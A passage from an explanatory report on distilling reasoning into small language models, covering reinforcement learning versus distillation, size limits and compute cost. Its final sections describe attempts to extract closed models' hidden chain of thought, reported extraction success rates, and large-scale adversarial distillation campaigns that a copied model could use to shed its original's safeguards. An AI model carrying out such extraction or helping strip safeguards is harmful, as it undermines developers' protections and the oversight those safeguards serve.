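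The claim about reinforcement learning has drawn several replies. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that pass@256 is almost bound to fall, whatever else the model learns. During their training, the model makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated chance of success per attempt is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 for that problem at almost exactly 100%. Further training on the problem can't noticeably raise it, but can make the model's answers less varied, so that it no longer solves other problems it used to solve occasionally.

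They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the same set of problems. On two hard tests, the last 15 passes raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7%, and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Behind the falling total, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while a larger number went the other way. When Chen and colleagues restricted training to problems with no successes at all, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. (GRPO would learn nothing from such problems. A scheme that gives wrong attempts a negative reward can still steer the model away from what has failed.)

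The newly solvable problems are weaker evidence than they appear, because a model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. With a 0.2% chance of success per attempt, it would fail all 256 about 60% of the time. The gain from training only on unsolved problems is stronger evidence.

A different reply is to combine reinforcement learning with teacher traces. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for problems near the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on teacher traces for about 20 of these problems, then used GRPO. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The method also chooses its training problems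 more carefully, so the traces may not explain the whole gain. Still, the result fits Yue and colleagues' account fairly well, since a few outside examples helped the models solve problems they had rarely or never solved alone.

It is still unclear whether much longer reinforcement learning could do this without a teacher. Yue and colleagues say they don't know. Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled training widened a model's range, but Chen and colleagues' experience suggests that just repeating the same problems for longer makes things worse.

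### Distillation and reinforcement learning compared

Someone with a small open model and a limited budget needs to know whether distillation or reinforcement learning gives the better result. The best-known comparison is DeepSeek's, on a 32-billion-parameter model. Distillation from R1 beat more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning by almost 26 points on AIME 2024, by 62.1% to 55.0% on GPQA Diamond, and by 17 points on programming problems.

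Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, got the opposite result. They trained students on the same questions using distillation, reinforcement learning, or distillation followed by reinforcement learning. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests.

| Student | Before training | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Both in sequence |
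|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |

Reinforcement learning beat distillation for every student here, and also for two larger ones that the researchers lacked the resources to train in sequence. The gap was widest for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 64.7% with reinforcement learning and 36.6% with distillation. The only exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which tended to write Python code and invent the output. Reinforcement learning made this more common, while training on the teacher's traces, which contained no code, eliminated it.

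The two results probably differ because of the teachers. DeepSeek's teacher was R1, which is about twenty times the size of the student and supplied 800,000 samples. Most of Javaheri and colleagues' students learned from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning, and they saw only one trace per question. Their tests are also much easier than AIME, and they capped answers at 2,048 tokens, too short for the sort of reasoning R1 does. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to how much a student could gain from a much stronger teacher.

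The advantage of distilling first and then applying reinforcement learning is more likely to carry over to larger models, although Javaheri and colleagues could test it only on students with up to 3 billion parameters. The advantage was large for Llama and Gemma but tiny for the Qwen models. The pass@k results suggest an explanation. Distillation did more to widen the range of problems a student could solve in many attempts, while reinforcement learning did more to improve its accuracy on a single attempt. Distilling first therefore gives reinforcement learning more correct attempts to reinforce. DeepSeek also used this order to build R1 itself.

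### Newer problems and other subjects

AIME 2024 took place in early 2024 and Alibaba released Qwen2.5 that September, so the model's training data may well include the questions and worked solutions. Such contamination alone can't explain why Sky-T1 did so much better than the model it came from, since both had the same pretraining, but learning to reason at length might make it easier for a model to reproduce a solution it has partly memorized.

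Yu and colleagues also tested their four students on AIME 2026, which is more recent than any of the models, so the students could not have seen its problems in training. The average score rose from 1.3% to 5.5% with correct traces and to 5.6% with wrong ones. Correct traces had raised the average on AIME 2024 by a similar amount, from 2.9% to 8.0%, so familiarity with the old problems was probably not the main cause of the gains. However, the gains are very small. A student scoring 5.5% solves fewer than two of the 30 problems, so these results give little evidence of whether a student at o1's level would do as well on new problems as on old ones.

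Nvidia's student model scored 84.0% on AIME 2025, only five points below its score on AIME 2024, which is some evidence that leaked problems don't explain its results. But the version of R1 that taught it came out in May 2025, three months after the 2025 exam, so the student could have learned leaked problems from R1's traces even if its own pretraining ended before the exam.

Sky-T1 did less well outside mathematics and programming. The table gives NovaSky's own figures.

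| Test | Before training | Sky-T1 | QwQ (teacher) | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 43.3% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, hard problems | 9.8% | 17.9% | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 45.5% | 56.8% | 52.5% | 75.2% |

The student matched o1-preview on competition mathematics and hard programming problems but scored 18 points lower on graduate-level science. The student and its teacher, both Qwen models, seem to lack the necessary science knowledge, and 17,000 traces, only about 1,000 of them on science and puzzles, could not supply it. Imperfect copying does not explain the gap, because the student scored slightly higher than its teacher in science. OpenAI's o1-mini has the same weakness in science.

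The student model's factual recall stays about the same or gets worse. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a general-purpose 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 mathematics samples, half of them Chinese translations, and tested it on tasks outside mathematics. Its SimpleQA score went from 10.6% to 10.4%, and its score on a Chinese test of general facts fell from 69.1% to 62.7%. The model became less likely to go along with a user's false assumptions, and its scores on open-ended questions rose by 6 to 10 points. Its score on one of three safety tests fell from 92.0% to 86.5%.

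Training on reasoning traces can also weaken a student's multilingual ability. Li and colleagues found that training on 17,000 R1 traces lowered their student's score on grade-school mathematics in several languages from 42.3% to 33.7%, while more than tripling its AIME score. The student's general knowledge and ability to follow instructions stayed about the same.

The best evidence for a general skill comes from training on science and testing on mathematics. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on science questions alone, its average over the five mathematics tests rose from 19.1% to 44.6%, slightly above the 42.8% it reached after training on mathematics traces. The student had apparently learned something that both subjects use.

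Some of what the student learns may be mundane. Before training, the same model scored 16.2% on GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options and random guessing would get 25%. A model can only score that low if it often fails to give a usable answer. After training on mathematics traces it scored 29.6%, 13 points higher but still not much better than guessing. Base models have never learned to answer questions in a set format, so part of any gain may come from learning to finish with a usable answer. Sky-T1's student was already a capable chat model, so its gains are easier to attribute to reasoning.

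### Which view of transfer the evidence favours

The view that imitation copies only style fits the evidence worst. It predicts that a student trained on reasoning traces will sound thoughtful but be no better at mathematics. This is true of students trained on shuffled traces, but students trained on intact traces do far better. The view's warning that imitation produces narrow gains has held up, though. A student can equal o1-preview in mathematics and remain well behind it in science, and mathematical reasoning can't supply facts the student never learned.

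The experiments best fit the view that reasoning can be carried over with little training. Students improve after training on a few thousand traces for problems they could already solve, even when many of the traces are wrong. That is hard to explain unless the base model already had most of the abilities it needed. But supporters of this view overstate it when they suggest that a thousand examples are enough. Students trained on a thousand traces still score about 30 points below the student trained on five million, and a student that learns from a good teacher can also solve problems that its base model almost never could.

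The view that new ability needs reinforcement learning applies to an earlier stage, when teachers such as o1 and R1 were trained. A student that has learned from a teacher's traces can still gain from reinforcement learning of its own. To match the o-series' existing performance in mathematics, outsiders have mostly needed a good open teacher and a base model that already knew enough. None of these experiments shows that distillation alone can produce a student that surpasses every available teacher.

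## How small the student can be

The students that came close to o1 in mathematics, or passed it, had 32 billion parameters, which take up 16 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. That suits a powerful home computer, but a phone needs a model about a tenth of that size. NovaSky, the team behind Sky-T1, reported little gain from training smaller students, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Bespoke-Stratos, another project from early 2025, then succeeded with a 7-billion-parameter student and better data, so size alone can't explain NovaSky's result. Researchers have since looked for the size at which transfer weakens, and it depends heavily on how they train the student.

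### The small-model learnability gap

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on correct solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared long reasoning traces from QwQ-32B-Preview with short solutions from a chat model of the same size. They also compared short solutions from a 72-billion-parameter chat model with those from a 3-billion-parameter one. The table shows how each choice changed the student's average score on five mathematics tests, in percentage points.

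| Student | Long traces instead of short solutions | Large teacher instead of small teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +13.7 | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +3.8 | +4.3 |

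Long traces were the worse choice for every student with up to 3 billion parameters and the better choice for every larger one. Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. They say that the smaller students also don't benefit consistently from a stronger teacher, but in these averages a large teacher no longer lowers scores at 3 billion parameters. Some of the differences are also tiny. Each student answered each question only once, and two AIME questions account for 1.3 of the 3.1 points that Qwen2.5-3B lost.

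A 1.5-billion-parameter model that specialises in mathematics had a much smaller gap than a general model of the same size. Li and colleagues therefore suspect that small students struggle partly because they lack knowledge of the subject. They also found that the tokens training promoted or demoted most were mainly words such as "wait" and "but", which belong to the teacher's style.

The proposed remedy is to mix one long trace with every four short solutions. Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.9% when trained on this mix, compared with 43.4% on short solutions alone and 40.3% on long traces alone. Its answers averaged about 1,250 tokens, compared with 580 after training on short solutions and 3,380 after training on long traces. Mixing solutions from a large and a small teacher in the same proportion worked almost as well, at 45.8%.

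*MI-Distillation* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) retested these mixtures with a newer long-trace teacher and different tests. Only mixing teachers still beat short solutions alone, by about one point for each of two 3-billion-parameter students. Mixing long and short traces did worse than short solutions alone, by 3.2 points for the Qwen student and 2.1 for the Llama student. Lan and colleagues stopped answers at 8,192 tokens, half the limit in the original experiment, which may have cut off some of the longer ones.

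### Training that makes a small model worse

Li and colleagues compared two kinds of training, so the table can't show whether long traces help or harm a small model. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, compared models with and without this training. They fine-tuned nine models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 220,000 of R1's mathematics traces.

After training on 8,000 traces, models of every size got worse. Google's Gemma-3-1B kept only about a quarter of its original accuracy, and even Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%. Larger models needed less additional data to recover. The 14-billion-parameter model was well above its original accuracy after 16,000 traces, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model was slightly above after 32,000. The two weakest models were still below their original accuracy after 220,000 traces, with Qwen2.5-0.5B down from 14%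 to 11% and Gemma-3-1B down from 24% to 15%.

Luo and colleagues think small models pick up the habits of long reasoning before the skill. After training on 8,000 traces, the share of answers in which the Qwen models reconsidered their work jumped from under 5% to about 75%. In the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, such answers were about 2,000 tokens longer than the rest. A longer answer gives a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices an error would finish a 15-step solution correctly 86% of the time, but a 90-step solution only 40% of the time.

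One test used plain arithmetic problems with 5 to 15 operations, so that knowledge and planning would not affect the results. After training on 8,000 traces, Qwen2.5-7B wrote six times as much on these problems, and its accuracy fell by 30%. It often restated the same equation several times and still got it wrong.

The learnability gap's boundary at 3 billion parameters may partly reflect too little data, because Li and colleagues used 7,500 problems, close to the amount that did the most damage in Luo and colleagues' experiments. The score straight after distillation can also be misleading. Luo and colleagues found that training on a large set of traces improved the results of later reinforcement learning, even when the traces had initially made the model worse.

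*Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) examines students that had got worse. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned three models of at most about a billion parameters using LoRA, which confines the changes in each layer to a few directions (16 here). Some teachers reasoned at length and others answered briefly. The students of the long-reasoning teachers had five to eight of the 16 directions in common, and Kim and colleagues deleted these from the trained students. The table shows averages over nine teacher-student combinations.

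| Student | Average answer length | Accuracy on MATH-500 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 813 tokens | 26.9% |
| After training on long traces | 4,820 tokens | 13.9% |
| After deleting the shared directions | 1,075 tokens | 24.7% |

Training on long traces made these students reason at length without improving their mathematics, and removing the habit recovered most of the performance they had lost. In several combinations, however, deleting random directions of the same update worked nearly as well, so the habit is less localized than this result suggests. Kim and colleagues also trained on fewer than 2,300 problems, and acknowledge that their students may be in the dip that Luo and colleagues describe.

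### Traces that a small student can follow

If a small student can't follow the teacher's traces, a developer can change the traces. Lan and colleagues did this by blending two teachers. They took QwQ-32B, which reasons at length, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which answers briefly, and averaged them parameter by parameter:

blended parameter = λ × brief model's parameter + (1 − λ) × reasoning model's parameter

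Both models belong to the same family, so averaging them produces a working model. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the resulting teachers' solutions get gradually shorter. The 3-billion-parameter students usually learned most from a teacher with an intermediate λ.

For each problem, Lan and colleagues then chose the correct solution that best suited the student. They calculated each token's surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability the student gave that token. They multiplied this by (1 − U)⁴, where U is the total probability the student gave to more likely tokens. The solution's score is the sum of these products divided by its total surprisal. If a token had a probability of 0.3 and no other token was more likely, its surprisal of 1.20 counts in full. If a token had a probability of 0.1 and more likely tokens had a total probability of 0.8, its surprisal of 2.30 counts for almost nothing. A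 high score therefore means that most of what is new to the student in the solution is close to something it might have written.

With this method, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 40.2% over seven tests, compared with 37.8% when trained on short solutions and 32.3% when trained on long traces. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 32.9%, compared with 30.7% and 27.7%. The method makes the teacher's reasoning easier to learn, but it hardly brings the students closer to the o-series, since they still solved only 5% to 7% of the AIME 2024 problems.

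Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation via Adaptive Prefix Alignment*, tackled the later parts of a trace, where they found that the student becomes less and less certain what the teacher will write. Their method keeps only as much of the trace as the student needs:

1. The student reads the first half of the trace and judges whether it contains enough to solve the problem.
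2. If it does, the student tries a shorter opening, and if not, a longer one. Halving the range each time finds the cut-off point in about seven judgements, whereas going sentence by sentence takes about 140.
3. The student writes the rest of the solution itself.
4. If the final answer is right, the student trains on the teacher's opening followed by its own ending.

Adapting the traces shortened the average training text for a 7-billion-parameter student from about 9,300 tokens to 5,500. The smallest student, Llama-3.2-3B, gained most. It solved 39.8% of MATH500 before training, 43.6% after training on 1,000 full traces and 48.4% after training on the adapted ones. For students with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, adapting the traces added less than one point on MATH500. The 7-billion-parameter student's average over four tests rose by 3.7 points, but 3.3 of those points came from four AIME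 questions.

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on a thousand full traces without harming it, although training on 8,000 harmed every model that Luo and colleagues tested. Liu and colleagues used LoRA and a carefully selected set of problems, and either could explain the difference. Their method also relies on the student's own judgement, which they warn may fail in smaller models.

### What a 4-billion-parameter student can reach

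The strongest evidence against a limit at or just above 3 billion parameters is DASD-4B-Thinking, which Yan and colleagues distilled from gpt-oss-120b. They started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a chat model from Alibaba, and trained it in three stages on about 448,000 samples.

Training began with the teacher's low-temperature answers, which are easier to learn, and then moved on to more varied ones. In a smaller trial, training on 50,000 answers of each kind in that order brought the student to 81.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 78.9% for 100,000 varied answers. The last and smallest stage used the teacher's completions of the student's unfinished attempts.

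Yan and colleagues also chose which answers to train on, favouring those with many sentences to which the teacher assigned a much higher probability than the student did. They did this because fine-tuning makes every token in a trace more likely, including tokens to which the student already assigns a higher probability than the teacher does. With 50,000 varied answers, this selection raised the AIME 2025 score from 76.1% to 79.2%. Lan and colleagues' rule instead favours text close to what the student would already produce. A more capable student can perhaps learn from less familiar text, but neither paper compares the two rules on the same model.

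| Stage | Samples | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 47.4% | 35.1% | 62.5% |
| Low-temperature answers | 105,000 | 74.0% | 50.6% | 67.7% |
| Varied answers | 330,000 | 83.0% | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| Student attempts completed by the teacher | 12,700 | 83.3% | 67.5% | 68.4% |

The next table compares the finished student with other open models. Yan and colleagues took the other models' scores from their developers' reports, so the test conditions may differ.

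| Model | Parameters | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASD-4B-Thinking | 4 billion | 83.3% | 69.3% | 68.4% |
| Mistral 3 | 3 billion | 72.1% | 54.8% | 53.4% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 32 billion | 63.6% | 59.1% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 72.9% | 65.7% | 68.4% |
| AM-thinking-v1 | 32 billion | 74.4% | 70.3% | – |
| Nvidia Nemotron Ultra | 253 billion | 72.5% | 68.1% | 76.0% |

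In mathematics, the student scores only about three points below o3-mini's 86.5%. At 4 bits per parameter, it would take up about 2 gigabytes, small enough for a phone, though that compression might lower its scores.

However, the starting model, made by Alibaba, could already solve nearly half of AIME 2025 before it was trained on the 448,000 samples, and Alibaba's own reasoning version of the same size scored 81.3%. The starting model also came out in August 2025, six months after the exam, so its training data may have included the questions. Even so, the early results would have made a score of 72% seem unlikely for a 3-billion-parameter model. Better starting models and far more data have lowered the limit on size, but none of these studies establishes where it now lies. The evidence for a lasting limit is strongest for models with about a billion parameters or fewer.

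### Reasoning without the facts

DASD-4B-Thinking improved much less in science than in mathematics. On AIME 2025, it closed about 80% of the gap between its starting score and the 92.5% that OpenAI reports for its teacher, gpt-oss-120b. It closed only 34% of the gap on GPQA Diamond, where the teacher scores 80.1%. The 330,000 varied answers added nine points in mathematics and nothing in science. DASD-4B-Thinking beats Nvidia's 253-billion-parameter model by 11 points on AIME 2025 but trails it by 8 on GPQA Diamond.

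A model can work out a proof or a calculation from a few general rules, but it must have stored a fact such as the boiling point of a particular compound. How much it can store depends more on its total parameters than on its active ones. Yan and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, of which only 3 billion are active, on the same 105,000 low-temperature answers. It scored 72.3% on GPQA Diamond, against 67.7% for the 4-billion-parameter student at the same stage, and did less arithmetic per token. This comparison is only suggestive, because the larger model may also have started from a higher score.

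Search is the obvious remedy for missing facts, and web search and code together helped gpt-oss-20b catch up with the larger gpt-oss-120b on Humanity's Last Exam. But search takes time, needs a network connection, and sends queries off the user's machine, which gives up some of the privacy of running a model locally. The model must also be able to choose useful queries and recognise bad sources. Longer reasoning is a poor substitute for search because it can help only when the model can derive the answer from facts it has already learned.

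A student can also lose track of a long chain of thought, which is a different problem from missing facts. Yan and colleagues had their student retry 50,000 of its training problems after most of its training, and in 15,000 cases it still hadn't finished when its answer was one and a half times as long as the teacher's. Training on traces may itself make a model worse at finding information in long texts. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reports this effect in two models, with 5 billion and 9 billion parameters, while ordinary instruction tuning mostly preserved or improved the ability. Both models are hybrids, which replace some of their attention with a mechanism that needs less computation, so the result may not apply to ordinary models. Longer thinking makes it harder for a model to keep track, and so can search, because every page the model reads adds to the text it must follow.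 Running code can help by replacing a long written calculation with one short result.

A small student can't reproduce everything its teacher does, so it matters whether training favours covering all the teacher's methods or mastering a few. Search doesn't remove this limit. Longer thinking can partly make up for it, since a model that often makes mistakes can still succeed if it has room to notice them and try again. On AIME, gpt-oss-20b nearly matched gpt-oss-120b by thinking longer.

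### The cost of thinking longer

A small model that thinks for longer may lose some of its cost advantage. For each token it writes, a model does about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, so:

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens written

Suppose a 4-billion-parameter model needs 20,000 tokens to solve a problem that larger models solve in 4,000.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens written | Operations |
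|---|---|---|---|
| Small student | 4 billion | 20,000 | 160 trillion |
| A 32-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters | 32 billion | 4,000 | 256 trillion |
| Qwen3 235B A22B | 22 billion | 4,000 | 176 trillion |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 billion | 4,000 | 41 trillion |

Because the small model writes five times as much text, it needs less computation than a larger model only if the larger model has more than 20 billion active parameters. It needs slightly less computation than Qwen3 235B A22B and about four times as much as gpt-oss-120b.

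The rule also makes the small model look more efficient than it is, because it leaves out the work of comparing each new token with earlier ones. In a model that compares each token with all the earlier ones, that work grows with the square of the text's length, so writing five times as many tokens takes about 25 times as many comparisons.

A company with a large GPU therefore has little reason to run the 4-billion-parameter model on hard problems if gpt-oss-120b can solve them in far fewer tokens. A phone can't hold gpt-oss-120b's 65 gigabytes, so its owner has to use a smaller model and accept longer waits and more battery use. At 20 tokens a second, a 20,000-token answer takes nearly 17 minutes.

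## Whether hiding the chain of thought prevents transfer

The most successful small students learned from teachers such as R1 and gpt-oss-120b, whose full reasoning anyone can read. Developers of the strongest closed models hide this reasoning. Hiding it gives them control over who can copy their models if a student needs the exact text of its teacher's reasoning, but much less control if answers and summaries are nearly as useful.

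### What outsiders see and why OpenAI hides the rest

OpenAI's customers normally see a model's final answer, a summary of its reasoning and its interactions with tools, such as the searches it runs. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026) calls the exact chain of thought "protected reasoning" and says it is especially valuable for training another model because it can contain information that the final answer leaves out.

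OpenAI's reasons for hiding the chain of thought have shifted since 2024. At that time, it said it wanted to monitor unaltered reasoning, which could be awkward to show customers, and it also cited competitive advantage. It now puts more weight on misuse, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. Monitoring explains why OpenAI avoids training the reasoning to be presentable, but not why it hides the reasoning from outsiders. OpenAI also didn't directly train the reasoning of gpt-oss, which anyone can read.

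Other closed developers are also concerned about copying. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists collecting chains of thought among the most urgent forms of unauthorized distillation.

### What a student loses without the traces

Small student models perform very badly when trained only on a teacher's final answers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compares such students with ones trained on the teacher's full reasoning traces. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems, and MATH is a harder set from competitions.

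| Student | GSM8K, full traces | GSM8K, answers only | MATH, full traces | MATH, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 4.2% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 5.2% | 15.4% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% | 6.1% | 44.2% | 10.4% |

Hiding the chain of thought still leaves some reasoning visible, because a closed model's answer to a mathematics problem usually includes a worked solution. Huang and colleagues trained a student model on solutions that o1 had written out for the user, and it did about as well as o1-preview on AIME. A student trained only on final answers would probably learn to answer straight away, which would leave it almost no room to compute.

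The loss is smaller in tasks where the student can also learn from the teacher's actions. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student trained on the teacher's actions and reasoning completed 41.5% of tasks on websites, compared with 33.6% for a student trained on the actions alone. Cutting each piece of reasoning off after 500 characters lowered the rate to 31.0%, and cutting it off after 250 lowered it to 26.8%, so truncated reasoning was worse than none. Another student learned from a teacher with a larger thinking budget and completed only 24.4%. The researchers suspect that more of this teacher's thinking was hidden, so its visible reasoning was closer to a summary.

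Still, the teacher's exact words may not be the best training data for the student. *TraceForge* (2026) kept the questions and answers the same and changed only the reasoning between them. Training on reasoning in a style familiar to the student beat training on the teacher's own reasoning by 3.7 points in one comparison and 7.1 in another. This fits the finding that small student models learn more from traces they can follow.

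Javaheri and colleagues provide the strongest independent evidence that hiding reasoning traces may do little to prevent transfer. They compared student models trained on full traces with students trained on material derived from what a closed model's users can see. The students trained on full traces seemed better right after distillation, but both groups performed about equally well after reinforcement learning.

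The researchers saw something similar when they altered the teacher's text to make it harder to learn from. Even an alteration that made the teacher 30% less accurate had almost no effect on a student with 0.5 billion parameters after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can apparently compensate for poor initial training, provided the student has learned enough to produce some correct attempts.

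They conclude that a developer can't protect its model's reasoning if it reveals enough for someone to roughly reconstruct it. The developer could reveal less, but removing steps from a mathematical proof would equally harm a researcher who needs the proof and a competitor who wants to train on it.

These experiments used small students and fairly easy mathematics, so they can't settle whether summaries are enough for a larger student to learn tasks that take hours of work.

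### OpenAI's transfer study

OpenAI tested this in an internal study described in its November post. It trained two versions of one pretrained student model on a stronger model's programming and defensive cybersecurity work. One version learned from the exact traces, and the other from what users normally see, including the summaries. OpenAI then gave both a light round of reinforcement learning.

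It tested them on the cybersecurity benchmarks ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers. The scores below come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news site's account of OpenAI's charts. The largest thinking budget was about 520,000 tokens, with some tokens weighted more than others.

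| Test | Stage | Thinking budget | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | Largest | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | Largest | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | Largest | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | Largest | 30.6% | 38.4% |
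| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | About 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |

At the largest budget, the student trained on the exact traces clearly outscored the one trained on summaries on both tests, even after reinforcement learning. The student trained on summaries still scored 73% as high on ExploitBench and 80% as high on SEC-bench Pro.

Reinforcement learning made a bigger difference than training on the exact traces. It raised the summary-trained student's SEC-bench Pro score by 29.1 points, while the trace-trained student finished 7.8 points ahead. On both tests, the summary-trained student's final score was well above the trace-trained student's score before reinforcement learning.

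With a small budget, the summary-trained student did better. Press accounts differ on how large the budget must be for the trace-trained student to pull ahead. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that after reinforcement learning it led only at the largest budget tested, whereas Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* mentions an advantage at "higher inference budgets". The reversal may occur because exact traces teach a student to reason at length, which hurts its performance if it has to stop early. Small students trained on long mathematics traces have a similar problem.

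This would also help reconcile the study with the results of Javaheri and colleagues. They limited answers to 2,048 tokens, so their student models could apply little of what exact traces might teach about very long reasoning. Hidden traces may matter most for problems that take hundreds of thousands of tokens to solve.

OpenAI concludes that protecting its models' reasoning can limit the transfer of dangerous cyber skills. The results at the largest budget support this, but only for one student model and one training procedure, and OpenAI says it will test others. Nobody has replicated the study, and outsiders would struggle to because they lack the exact traces. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it sells access to closed models and wants the government's help against distillation.

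Outsiders have at times recovered hidden reasoning from closed models, though OpenAI has since made this harder. In the company's own tests, one kind of attempt worked 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra as first released and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. Stronger protection also inconveniences legitimate customers. Anthropic says its new filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but it charges for blocked requests and has asked some developers to redesign their software, according to 日本時事新聞.

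### Why hiding came too late for the o-series

The o-series' reasoning is much easier to reproduce than GPT-6 Astra's. Models distilled from R1 have already matched or passed o1 in mathematics, and developers can now also use gpt-oss-120b as a teacher. They therefore don't need the o-series' hidden traces to build a small model with o-series mathematical ability.

Hiding the chain of thought may have delayed outsiders at first, when they had only o1's written solutions to work with. But that delay ended when DeepSeek published a strong reasoning model, and OpenAI can't bring it back by protecting newer models better.

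Hiding the chain of thought can still slow down anyone trying to match the best closed models, because there may be no equally strong open model to learn from. A small lead in reasoning could then be worth protecting, even if competitors can get most of the ability from summaries and reinforcement learning.

### Accusations of copying

If DeepSeek copied R1's reasoning from OpenAI, R1 is not evidence that outsiders can reproduce such reasoning on their own. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had found signs that DeepSeek had used its models' outputs to build a competing model, against its terms of use. OpenAI offered no concrete evidence, according to Mezha.Media's *OpenAI каже, що китайська DeepSeek незаконно використала її ШІ-моделі* (2025), but said that it and Microsoft had investigated and blocked accounts linked to DeepSeek in 2024. Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, said he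 wouldn't be surprised if DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs, since many start-ups and universities use the outputs of commercial models.

DeepSeek says that OpenAI's outputs got into its pretraining data only by accident, through web pages. OpenAI's models did not normally display their chains of thought, so ordinary copies of their answers would not have included that reasoning.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting Claude's outputs on a large scale. In June, it also accused Alibaba, another Chinese company, of distillation. The details in the table come from IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, and OKDIARIO.

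| Made public | Accuser | Accused | Claim | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Activity suggesting attempts to distil American models, which OpenAI described to Congress | OKDIARIO |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | More than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts | IBTimes UK |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Alibaba | Distillation of its models | The Indian Express |
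| September 2026 | Anthropic | Moonshot | Almost 300,000 customer requests passed to Anthropic in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts | Tom's Hardware |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | People associated with Moonshot | A central part in a July campaign to extract hidden reasoning, with 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users at its peak | Tom's Hardware |
| October 2026 | Unnamed sources quoted by The Information | DeepSeek and Moonshot | Heavy use of GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train their latest models | IBTimes UK |

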